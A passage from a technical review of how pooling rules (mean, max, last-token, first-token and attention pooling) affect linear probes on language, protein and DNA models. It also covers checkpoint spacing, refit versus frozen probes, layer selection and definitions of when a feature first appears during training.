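The model has recorded each object's colour, and a probe on either noun would find it. But the mean doesn't preserve which colour goes with which object unless the model also records something specific to the combination "red cube".

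Covariance pooling, one of the methods that Sarfati and colleagues use, can recover such pairings. It applies two learned maps, *L* and *R*, to each hidden state and averages the products of the results:

$$Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (L^\top h_i)(R^\top h_i)^\top$$

An entry of *Z* that multiplies "red" by "cube" is large when both occur at the same position. But like the mean, *Z* doesn't show where that position is in the sentence.

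### A signal at one position in a hundred

Suppose a feature adds 5 to the probe's score at one of 100 positions, and each position has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the feature's position, the signal-to-noise ratio is 5. Mean pooling divides the signal by 100, to 0.05, but the noise by only √100, to 0.1, so the ratio falls to 0.5. If half of the inputs contain the feature, the best threshold classifies about 99% of them correctly at the feature's position and about 60% after mean pooling.

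In general, a signal of size *a* at *k* of *n* positions has this ratio after mean pooling:

$$\frac{ka/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{ka}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Mean pooling is a good choice when the signal is weak and widespread. A signal of 0.5 at each of 100 positions has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 at any one position and 5 in the mean. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar factor for simplified transformers. Its upper bound on the chance that two similar inputs end up far apart is √*n* times lower with mean pooling than with last-token pooling.

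Assuming independent noise makes the mean look better than it is. The hidden states of one text all reflect its topic and style, and averaging doesn't remove that shared variation. If the noise at any two positions has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.33 instead of 0.1, and the ratio drops to 0.15.

Taking the maximum score works much better for the isolated signal. The largest of 100 noise values averages about 2.5, well below the 5 that the feature adds, and a threshold of about 3.4 classifies 96% of inputs correctly. The method is still worse than reading the right position, because every extra position is another chance for a large noise value. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which max pooling strengthens signals active in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers.

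That calculation takes the maximum over scores, whereas max pooling usually means taking the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate across positions, before any scoring. The difference is large when a feature's direction combines many coordinates. A signal of norm 5 spread evenly over 100 coordinates adds only 0.5 to each, so the maximum in each coordinate will usually come from noise at another position.

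### Which positions can hold the information

Pythia, OLMo and most other current language models are causal, so the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha et al., 2024) gives the examples "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The hidden states of the first three words are identical in both, so a mean over all positions makes the sentences look more alike than they are. If two inputs of *n* tokens differ only in the last one, the difference between their means is exactly 1/*n* of the difference at the last position.

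The same limit applies to single words. "Fish" is a noun in "Fish swim" and a verb in "Fish carefully", but a causal model gives it the same hidden state in both. A probe at that position can't distinguish the two uses at any checkpoint, even if the model can once it reaches the second word. A probe on BERT could, because BERT's attention runs in both directions.

In a causal model, only the last position can draw on every token, which matters when a label depends on the whole input. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this as the reason for last-token pooling, and Tang and Yang (2024), in *Pooling and Attention*, point out that the last token loses its special role when attention is bidirectional. But the hidden state at the last position may not keep what the probe needs. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each sentence in a similarity test, last-token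 pooling, which had been accurate, performed badly. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) adds that compressing a long input into one position loses information, and argues that mean pooling is more robust to this.

For text embeddings, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* lists two remedies: averages that weight positions unequally and models retrained without the causal restriction. Retraining won't work for a series of checkpoints because it changes the model under study. Springer and colleagues instead give the model each sentence twice and pool only over the second copy, where even the early words can draw on the whole sentence. This needs no retraining, but a model has to learn to use the first copy, so a curve across checkpoints would probably reflect the growth of both that ability and the feature.

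How well first-token pooling works depends on whether training rewarded the model for putting a summary at the first position. BERT's training does this only narrowly, because it uses the vector at the first token, CLS, to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. *BERT* (2018) warns that without further training this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) hypothesizes that the vector draws mostly on tokens near the border between the two passages, where the evidence for that prediction lies. RoBERTa's training drops the task, so no objective directly rewards a summary at the first position.

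In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state depends only on its own embedding (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). If every input begins with the same start marker, first-token pooling returns the same vector for every input, and a probe can only learn to predict the most common label.

### How training can shift a pooled score

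The first token of a causal model is often unusual in another way. Many attention heads give it a large share of their attention whatever the token is, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to attend to. The first token also usually has massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four among about 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In that model, massive activations appear on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

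Models acquire both massive activations and attention sinks during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in Pythia models at step 0. By the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model and 3,200 times the median in the largest. Gu and colleagues trained a small LLaMA-style model, and its sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or later with a lower learning rate. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that in two Pythia models, sinks and a first-token vector with a very large norm emerged together around step 1,000. These timings agree well when measured in tokens, at one to two billion for the small model and about two billion for Pythia.

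Many probe scores rise in the same early period. The change continues after the sinks have formed. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the ratio peaks early and then falls in the first few and last few layers, but keeps rising in the middle layers until the end of training.

If the first token's hidden state is 1,000 times as long as the others, it contributes a vector 10 times as long as an ordinary hidden state to a mean over 100 tokens. The other 99 together contribute a vector at most as long as one ordinary hidden state. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one sufficiently long hidden state makes the whole set of hidden states nearly one-dimensional. The difference in length is smaller in some models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's hidden state in GPT-2 Medium is nearly ten times as long as the others, so it would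 contribute a vector only about a tenth as long as an ordinary hidden state to the same mean.

A large contribution needn't harm a linear probe. If the first token's vector *c* is always the same and every input has the same length, it adds a constant to every mean, and the probe's own constant *b* cancels it. In practice it varies for several reasons:

- **Length.** The contribution is *c*/*n*, so the means of a 10-token input and a 20-token input differ by *c*/20 whatever the words are.
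- **Punctuation.** In LLaMA2-7B, a text with a full stop or line break has four massive activations and a text with neither has two.
- **Spread.** The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141 across 100 texts. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces this to 1.4, which is still seven times the median magnitude of a single hidden state.

Since these variations affect only a few coordinates, a linear probe can give those coordinates almost no weight. Measures that compare whole vectors can't do this. Under cosine similarity, for example, the mean vectors of any two texts would look almost the same. In attention pooling, a small change in a query weight could greatly change how much attention a token gets. A weight of 0.01 on a coordinate with a value of 2,500 adds 25 to that token's score, enough to give it almost all the attention, while a weight of −0.01 almost excludes it.

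The arrival of a sink could put a dip or a jump in a pooled probe's training curve, but this is an inference, since none of these papers follows a pooled probe across checkpoints. Some evidence also suggests that the effect on classifiers is not large. In finished models, the linear classifiers of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues were most accurate at 25–75% of the model's depth, where massive activations are strongest.

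A pooled score can also change because the model copies information to new positions. Suppose the earlier signal of 5 at one position in 100 marks a plural subject. If a later checkpoint copies the mark to three other positions, the ratio after mean pooling rises from 0.5 to 2, and accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. A probe on the subject itself scores 99% at both checkpoints. With last-token pooling, accuracy would stay at chance until the mark reached the final position, so the curve would show when the mark was copied there rather than when the feature first appeared. Wherever the label has a known position, a second probe at that position can check for this. If the pooled score changes and the score at that position doesn't, the model has probably changed where or at what scale it stores the feature.

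### Matching the rule to the unit

The first choice should be to pool over the unit that carries the label and nothing else.

| What the label describes | What to give the probe |
|---|---|
| A word or speech sound | The mean over its own positions, or its last token in a causal model |
| A relation between two words | One pooled vector for each word, kept separate |
| A sentence, with evidence throughout (its language or topic) | The mean over all ordinary tokens |
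| A sentence, with evidence in one known place | The span at that place |
| A sentence, with evidence in an unknown place | The highest score over positions, or attention pooling |
| What a causal model has computed by a given point | The token at that point |

In a causal model, the last piece of a word is usually the safer choice, because the model can build up its representation of the word over its pieces. If the label depends on later words, as with "Fish", the researcher should also probe a later position. CLS pooling makes sense only if the model was trained on a task that uses the CLS vector, and even then mainly for labels related to that task.

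Special tokens and sinks should stay out of any mean, but the sink isn't always in the same place. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with a fixed start marker loses its sink when the marker is missing, whereas a model trained without one forms its sink on whatever token comes first. In the second case, the first word of every sentence may carry the huge values, and even span pooling on that word would include them. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the location also depends on the random seed and isn't always the first position. When they compared the three coordinates with the largest values across three runs of the same Pythia model, the runs had none in common, though in the run they followed closely, the top three stayed the same from about step 4,000 onwards.

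Measuring the norm of the hidden state at every position and checkpoint shows which positions become sinks. Those positions are best left out of the average at all checkpoints, including checkpoints before they became sinks, because dropping a position only once it becomes a sink would put a step in the curve. Another option is to scale every hidden state to norm 1 before averaging, so that each of the *n* positions contributes a vector of norm 1/*n* to the mean.

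## What happens to results when the pooling rule changes

Published comparisons disagree about how much the pooling rule matters. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 17 properties of text. Switching from last-token to mean pooling lowered the average score by only 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Ennadir and colleagues made the same switch on Llama3-8B, a closely related model, and its accuracy at classifying banking queries rose from 45% to 88%. Most of the disagreement arises from differences in which rules the studies compare and in whether the evidence for the label is spread over the sequence or sits at a few positions.

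### Small gaps between good rules

Agarwal's benchmark tests 19 pooling rules (a software fault made one of them identical to mean pooling) on three causal models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. For each property, such as academic tone, toxicity or hedging, a linear probe classified passages by whether they had it. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over all properties and models.

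| Rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical pooling, a window-based rule | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last-token | 0.764 |
| Max | 0.748 |
| Mean that gives common words less weight | 0.606 |
| First-token | 0.502 |

First-token pooling does no better than guessing, since every passage begins with the same start marker. The top four rules are close together, with max pooling last among them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* likewise reports that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, taking the highest score over tokens separated labels less well than using the last token.

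Pooling matters more for some properties than it does on average. Six of the 17, including academic tone, were so easy that most rules scored close to the maximum. On five others, scores stayed near or below chance. On the remaining six, which include toxicity and film-review sentiment, hierarchical pooling beat last-token pooling by 0.042 to 0.113. A gain of just 0.042 on each of these six would produce a gap of 0.015 in the overall average, and the actual gap was 0.016.

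Several of the hardest properties averaged about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Their negative examples were copies of the positive ones with the marker words removed or replaced. A probe that memorised one example in a pair would tend to give the other the same, wrong label, which may be why the scores fell below 0.5. Whatever the reason, we can't learn much about pooling from these properties.

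Agarwal concludes that how a concept's direction is computed from the pooled vectors matters about nine times as much as the pooling rule. The difference between the two class means gave an average AUROC of 0.737, and a method from representation engineering gave 0.591. But this compares the worst way of computing a direction with a good pooling rule. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.278, while the two best ways of computing a direction differ by only 0.006. For both choices, the good options perform almost equally well, and a bad one lowers AUROC considerably.

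### Where last-token and mean pooling swap places

Ennadir and colleagues compared pooling rules on tasks that need different information from the same models. One task, Banking, requires a label for a whole query. Another is next-token prediction on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, where a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten.

| Model | Banking, last-token | Banking, mean | Next token, last-token | Next token, mean |
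|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45.5% | 86.5% | 84.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 45.1% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 56.0% |

The next-token result is almost guaranteed. Training rewards a causal model for putting information about the next token at the last position, and averaging mixes that information with information about tokens that have already appeared. The Banking result is more informative, because nothing requires the last position to keep a summary of the query.

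Ennadir and colleagues also tested a weighted average with a learned weight for each position. On Mistral-7B, the learned weights were nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. The better pooling rule also depended on the task in time series models. With a small version of MOMENT, last-token pooling had a much lower error than mean pooling at forecasting road traffic (0.27 against 1.72), but a lower accuracy at classifying one set of series (76% against 88%).

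More flexible pooling didn't always help. Attention pooling reached 87.0% on Banking with GPT-2, but only 51% with Llama3-8B, where the standard deviation was 34 points. Instability that large would make a training curve very hard to interpret.

### Pieces of words

Researchers also have to choose a rule when a model splits one word into several tokens. Some early work on parsing found that this choice made no difference. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested it more widely, with nine rules, nine languages and two multilingual relatives of BERT, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Their probe was a small MLP. These are some of the results for mBERT's sixth layer:

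| Task | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0% | 90.7% |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5% | 77.1% |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| English part of speech | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Finnish named entities | 95.3 | 94.8 |

Finnish marks case with an ending, so the last piece of a word usually contains it. An attention rule that learned its own weights for the grammatical tasks gave the last piece the most weight in more than 80% of words. Named entities differ because context and the start of a name both help to identify them.

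The choice of language can hide the effect of changing the pooling rule. mBERT splits only 14% of English words but 67% of Finnish ones, so someone who studied only English would probably conclude that the rule hardly matters.

### Proteins

Mean pooling is the usual choice for protein models, and it does well when the target is a kind of average. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) compared it with max pooling, the start token alone and several general compression methods. They used ESM-2, a model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, with a regularised linear regression as the probe. On a collection of varied proteins, mean pooling explained 20 to 80 percentage points more of the variance than the alternatives.

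The choice of targets accounts for at least part of this lead. Three of the 12 were the frequencies of particular amino acids and three were the shares of the protein in a helix, a strand or a coil, all proportions that a mean preserves. On 40 datasets of mutants, most of which differ from a reference protein by one or a few amino acids, the average lead was only 5 to 20 points. On some of those datasets, max pooling or a compression method did slightly better.

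Hoang and Singh (2025), in *Locality-aware pooling enhances protein language model performance across varied applications*, argue that averaging works poorly for mutants because a few positions can determine what a protein does. They tested attention pooling and a variant that needs less computation because it averages short windows before applying attention to them. One task was to predict the activity of mutants of β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Across five protein models, the windowed variant improved the rank correlation by a median of 35.5% over mean pooling.

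The windowed rule also had many more trainable parameters. When Hoang and Singh gave mean pooling as many, the windowed rule's median lead shrank to 1.6%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the extra trainable layers. For the brightness of mutant fluorescent proteins, the lead was about 6% with or without that correction, which is better evidence that local information mattered.

A convolutional network without a protein language model reached a correlation of 0.68 on brightness, close to the 0.71 reached by the best attention pooling rule. High scores with learned pooling are therefore weak evidence of what the protein model encodes.

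Tartici, Nayar and Altman (2025), in *Pool PaRTI*, weight positions without training any new parameters. Their method treats the model's attention matrices as a network of links between amino acids and runs PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages, on that network. An amino acid gets a large weight if other important ones attend to it. They tested the method on two protein language models, ESM-2 and protBERT.

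The benefit of switching from mean pooling to Pool PaRTI depended heavily on the model. The largest gain was in predicting where in the cell a protein is found, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The switch raised the MCC from 0.306 to 0.572 with ESM-2, but only from 0.406 to 0.410 with protBERT.

In a search for proteins with the same fold, even the ranking of the simple pooling rules depended on the model. CLS pooling was more precise than mean pooling with ESM-2 (0.496 against 0.474) but less precise with protBERT (0.248 against 0.326). Pool PaRTI takes its weights from the model's own attention, so across checkpoints the weights would change along with the hidden states, a drawback it shares with attention pooling.

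*Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences* (2022) argues that averaging is suboptimal for proteins in general, because distant parts of the chain interact in complex ways. One alternative is a learned bottleneck, in which a model must reconstruct the whole sequence from a single vector and so learns which information to store in it. This requires training a new component or model, so it is poorly suited to measuring what existing checkpoints contain.

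### DNA

When a probe fails to find local information, pooling isn't always the cause. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) compared probes on frozen DNA models with fine-tuned models, whose weights had adapted to the task. On promoters, the regions where a cell begins to copy a gene, the probes reached 95–100% of the fine-tuned scores on average. On splice sites, the exact points where the cell cuts and rejoins the copy, they reached 60–88%.

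HyenaDNA's 60% average may be too low, because the paper gives two very different scores, 0.475 and 0.736, for one of the three splice tasks. Using the higher score would raise the average to about 69%, still far below the result for promoters.

Mean pooling might have diluted the splice signal, so Datta and colleagues also tried max pooling, single tokens and averages that favour hidden states with large norms. On the combined splice task, the best of these alternatives scored 0.5243 for HyenaDNA, compared with 0.5240 for mean pooling and 0.956 after fine-tuning. Averaging only the five hidden states with the largest norms made probes on two other models 1.24 times as sensitive to single-letter changes in DNA, but the researchers report that this did not close the gap.

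A mean-pooled vector can still contain the splice signal, though. A fine-tuned DNABERT-2 scored 95.3 on the same task with mean pooling, while the frozen version scored 49.6 with the same pooling and type of classifier. Fine-tuning must have put the information into a form that averaging preserves. A probe at the splice site's position might also detect it in the frozen model, but the study tested only whole-sequence vectors.

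### Which model comes out ahead

Changing the rule can reverse a comparison between two models, even when both models get the same rule.

| Models and task | Under one rule | Under another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, text properties (AUROC) | Last-token: 0.777 and 0.764 | Mean: 0.767 and 0.775 |
| mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, French noun gender (accuracy) | First piece: 88.3% and 93.3% | Last piece: 96.7% and 93.5% |
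| ESM-2 and protBERT, location in the cell (MCC) | Mean: 0.306 and 0.406 | Pool PaRTI: 0.572 and 0.410 |

The protein reversal is by far the largest. Llama and Gemma differ by about 0.01 in each direction. The French test set had only 200 sentences, so a difference of a few points could be chance. In the Banking results, the gap between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B shrinks from 30 points with last-token pooling to less than one point with mean pooling, but their order doesn't change.

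Two checkpoints are also two models, so the same kind of reversal could happen between them.

### Where the information seems to be

Pooling can also change a conclusion about which layers hold a concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether telling Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a subject removes it from the hidden states. They trained linear probes to detect concepts at every layer and compared each probe's output on prompts that forbade a concept with its output on matched prompts that didn't mention it. They excluded cases in which the model mentioned the forbidden concept anyway.

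With last-token pooling, forbidding a concept raised the probe's output by at most 0.28, at layer 3. The effect was strongest in about the first four layers and then faded. With mean pooling, the increase reached 0.63 at layer 1 and stayed high through nearly the whole network. With pooling only over the tokens associated with the concept, the increase reached 0.81, at layer 4.

Taken alone, the last-token curve could suggest that the model encodes the forbidden concept and then loses it, while the mean-pooled curve suggests that the model retains the concept throughout. Both can be correct because they refer to different positions. A prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", and the hidden states of those words can identify the concept at every layer even if little of it remains at the last token.

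The words probably don't fully explain the result, because prompts that ruled out a description of the concept, without naming it, also raised the probe's output under all three rules. But a description contains related words, so this control doesn't fully separate the concept from the prompt's text.

Ács and colleagues found that the pattern across layers depends on the pooling rule even within single words. The advantage of the last piece over the first was largest in the lower layers and shrank higher up. For Finnish noun case, the last piece was up to eight times as accurate, so the first piece must have scored close to chance among the 12 cases. A layer curve based on the first piece would suggest that case appears well above the bottom of the network, but case is already easy to read from the last piece in the lower layers. The higher layers probably spread the information from the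 end of the word to its beginning.

### Spread-out and local evidence

Most of these results are consistent with the algebra of averaging positions or selecting one. Mean pooling does well when the evidence is spread out, as with tone or the frequency of an amino acid. Scores fall sharply when the pooling rule misses local evidence. Choosing the wrong piece of a Finnish noun lowers the score by 58 points, and averaging lowers GPT-2's score on next-token prediction by 46 points.

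Studies tend to find that the pooling rule matters little when they compare several sensible rules on targets that are spread across the sequence or readable from many positions, but that it decides the result when one of the rules misses the evidence.

Splice sites are an exception because the evidence for them is local, but no pooling rule helped much. The frozen model may not represent the feature in a form the probe can read, or every rule may miss its position. Comparing whole-sequence rules can't distinguish between these explanations.

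The location of the evidence also doesn't explain why last-token pooling does so badly on Banking but nearly as well as mean pooling in Agarwal's benchmark, since the labels in both describe whole texts. The number of classes may be part of the reason. Agarwal's probes are binary classifiers, for which one informative direction at the last position is enough. Banking has many possible labels, so the last position would have to encode many distinctions at once.

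### The effect on onset

The studies here all tested finished models, so none measured how the pooling rule affects onset, the training step at which a probe's score passes a stated threshold.

Changing the pooling rule could shift the onset substantially even when the final scores are close. Suppose a score is rising by one point every 1,000 steps as it approaches a threshold of 80%. A rule that always lowers the score by four points would delay the onset by 4,000 steps. If the score under the better rule levelled off at 83%, the score under the worse one would level off at 79% and never reach the threshold.

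The amount by which a pooling rule lowers probe performance may also change during training. For example, the gap between using first and last pieces could shrink across checkpoints, as it does from lower to higher layers, and the two rules would then give curves of different shapes.

Comparing pooling rules across training would add little compute to a study, because one pass over the sentences at each checkpoint provides the hidden states for every fixed rule, and linear probes are quick to fit. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules on a finished model. Doing the same at each checkpoint would give an onset for each rule, and a study could report the range of onsets instead of a single step.

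## Running the probe along a training run and dating when a feature appears

An onset date can't be more precise than the gap between two checkpoints. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through training to find when a word in the question began to influence the model's answer more than a misleading example in the prompt did. They dated the change to the interval between the checkpoints at 336 billion and 630 billion tokens.

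### Spacing the checkpoints

If each checkpoint is saved at twice the step of the previous one, every onset is uncertain by a factor of two, whether it falls near step 100 or step 100,000. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, an onset near step 100,000 is uncertain by only about 10%, but all onsets in the first 10,000 steps fall into one gap. Many probe scores rise most during those steps, so checkpoints should be closer together early in training than later.

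*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 200 steps per learning curve, with more of them from early training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), the gap between checkpoints grows linearly with the step number, which gives 222 checkpoints per run. de Heer Kloots and colleagues saved every step up to 100, every tenth up to 1,000, every hundredth up to 10,000 and so on, for a total of about 380 checkpoints in a run of 200,000 steps. They probed only every thousandth step up to 100,000, so their curves can't show how a score changed within the first 1,000 steps.

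The series should include step 0, because without it nobody can calculate the gain from training. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the score at step 0 needs its own mark at the edge of the plot.

The checkpoints are also worth checking for duplicates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because some of its public checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

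### Splits, settings and seeds

The researcher should split the labelled sentences into training, validation and test sets once, and use the same split at every checkpoint. Otherwise a change in score could come from a change of sentences. A probe fitted at one checkpoint and applied at another might also be tested on sentences it was trained on.

Most linear probes have a regularisation strength, which sets how strongly fitting shrinks the probe's weights towards zero. Researchers should choose it using a validation set or cross-validation within the training set. A strength that suits one checkpoint may not suit the next, because the scale of the hidden states changes during training. If the hidden states double in scale, the probe needs weights only half as large to give the same scores, so the same penalty constrains it less. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its training-set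 mean and dividing by its standard deviation) removes most of this dependence on scale, so researchers can choose from the same list of strengths at each checkpoint.

A probe's score depends partly on chance, both in fitting the probe and in training the model. Refitting the probe with different random seeds or samples of training sentences shows how much the score varies from one fit to another. For a linear probe, the sample matters more than the seed because the fitting problem is convex. Measuring the variation from the model's training requires several training runs, as in the MultiBERTs.

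van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs to each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so that each size has ten. Training was mostly consistent across runs, but two of the ten largest models were outliers whose loss had jumped suddenly during training. A study with only one run has no way to recognise an outlier.

Cross-validation folds can't replace extra training runs. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used both, with five folds of the data and two training runs for each training method. Folds also have overlapping training data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used eight folds, any two of which shared six of their seven training groups, and he warns that confidence intervals computed from such folds are too narrow.

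### Refit and frozen probes

A refit probe, trained anew at each checkpoint, shows whether a feature is decodable there along any direction. A frozen probe, trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, shows whether the original directions still work. Let *f_t* be the probe fitted at step *t*, and *H_t* the hidden states of the test sentences at that step. Then

$$\text{refit}(t) = \operatorname{score}(f_t, H_t), \qquad \text{frozen}(t) = \operatorname{score}(f_{t_0}, H_t)$$

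where *t₀* is the step at which the researcher fitted the frozen probe.

A fall in the frozen score can have several causes. Suppose half the words in a test set are nouns, and one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words. A probe with its boundary at 0 classifies every word correctly. The table shows three things further training could do.

| Change by the later checkpoint | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC | Refit accuracy |
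|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinate rises by 3 for every word | 50% | 1.0 | 100% |
| The distinction moves to another coordinate, leaving noise here | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| The distinction disappears from the hidden states | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The frozen probe has the same accuracy in all three cases. Refitting the probe distinguishes the third case from the other two. AUROC distinguishes the first two from each other because it depends only on whether nouns score higher than other words, not on where the boundary lies.

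*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The test prompts pair several entities with one-word tasks, and the probe has to recover the task of the entity in question. Over this training, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a refit probe fell only to 0.792.

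A refit probe can recover about half of the lost accuracy, so the frozen score alone could make training appear to have destroyed more information than it did. The paper explicitly rejects attributing 0.078 of the fall to moving directions and 0.072 to lost information. A refit linear probe can also lose accuracy because the feature has taken a less linear form, or because a limited training set is no longer enough to find it. In another analysis of the same training run, the paper reports no detected trend in the refit score, so even the evidence for a fall in decodability is mixed.

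*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that monitor models for safety. Fine-tuning often made frozen probes fail, but the signal usually remained in the new model and was no longer aligned with the old probe. Realigning the hidden states without labels sometimes made the probe work again.

A frozen probe's score can also stay stable while the feature's direction rotates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had trained further from those bases. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector. If the distance between the two averages stays the same, a 35° rotation still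 leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation along the old direction. For one group of successor models, Tsatsos found that 88–98% remained.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the directions of refit probes by measuring the angle between the subspaces of probes from consecutive checkpoints. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20° by the end. Most of the probes' F1 scores had levelled off by step 10,000, but the directions kept changing. Some of each angle probably comes from noise in fitting the probes. Comparing two probes fitted to different samples from the same checkpoint would show how much.

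Researchers can also test a probe from each checkpoint on all the later ones. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer benchmark questions correctly. A probe from step 400,000 of Apertus-8B, an open model, still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Answer correctness isn't a structural feature, though, and most grammatical scores would have levelled off long before step 400,000. For dating a feature, it may be more useful to train a probe on the last checkpoint and apply it unchanged to earlier ones, which shows when the model's final directions took shape.

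### One layer, the best layer or a mixture

Probing a single layer across training is simpler, but it may miss a feature that develops in another layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a fixed middle layer for its main Pythia comparisons. It also finds that in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the best layer and the final layer widened throughout training, to 0.317. Probing only the final layer would therefore have produced a much flatter curve.

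de Heer Kloots and colleagues instead plot the score of the best layer at each checkpoint, which shows whether a feature is decodable anywhere in the model. The identity of the best layer can be unstable even when the model doesn't change. For one of Tsatsos's base models, seven folds of the data selected a layer between 17 and 19, and the eighth selected layer 27. A jump of ten layers between two checkpoints might mean just as little. Tsatsos repeated his analysis with one fixed layer per model family as a check, and a study of checkpoints could do the same.

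Picking the best layer on the test set makes the score too high. Suppose a model has 12 layers, a probe's true accuracy is 0.85 at every one of them, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.018. The largest of 12 such errors averages 1.63 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring layer will score about 0.88 on average. In practice the layers share their test items, which makes their errors similar and the bias smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75 between layers, the bias halves to about 0.015.

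The bias also changes during training. It is largest when the layers score nearly the same and almost disappears when one is clearly best, so part of a rise or fall in the curve could come from how the layer was selected. Choosing the layer on the validation set and reporting its score on the test set avoids this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* drops a plot from an older analysis that chose layers by test accuracy.

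The third option is the learned mixture of layers that Liu and colleagues used for RoBERTa, and that van der Wal and colleagues also use:

$$h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, h_l$$

The mixture produces one score per checkpoint without a separate step to choose a layer. But the same probe weights apply to every layer, so the method works best when a feature lies along similar directions in several layers, or when the mixture puts most of its weight on one layer. The layer weights can also change between checkpoints, and plotting them beside the score would show whether the probe has started using different layers.

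### Four definitions of onset

Liu and colleagues date features by the number of steps a score takes to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its maximum. de Heer Kloots and colleagues use 95%. This measure gives early dates to features that start high. Take a score that rises from 0.80 at step 0 to 0.90. The threshold for 95% of the maximum is 0.855, which the score reaches after only 55% of its improvement. In general, the share of the improvement complete at a fraction *q* of the maximum is

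$$\frac{q\,s_{\max} - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0} = 1 - (1 - q)\,\frac{s_{\max}}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

If *s₀* is already above *q* times the maximum, the onset is step 0. One of Liu and colleagues' reasoning tasks had its highest score at step 0, so its onset by this measure would be step 0 even though the model never beat that score.

The alternative is to use a share of the improvement over step 0. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of onset for words, as the first step at which a measure has covered a set percentage of the distance from its initial value to its endpoint. For a score that rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 95% of the improvement is reached at 0.895. The two definitions are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues call their 97% figure for grammatical features a share of the *improvement* but define the measure as a share of the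 maximum. In the example above, 97% of the maximum is 0.873, which is only 73% of the improvement.

The choice can shift an onset by tens of thousands of steps. Suppose the score approaches 0.90 exponentially:

$$s(t) = 0.90 - (0.90 - s_0)\, e^{-t/10{,}000}$$

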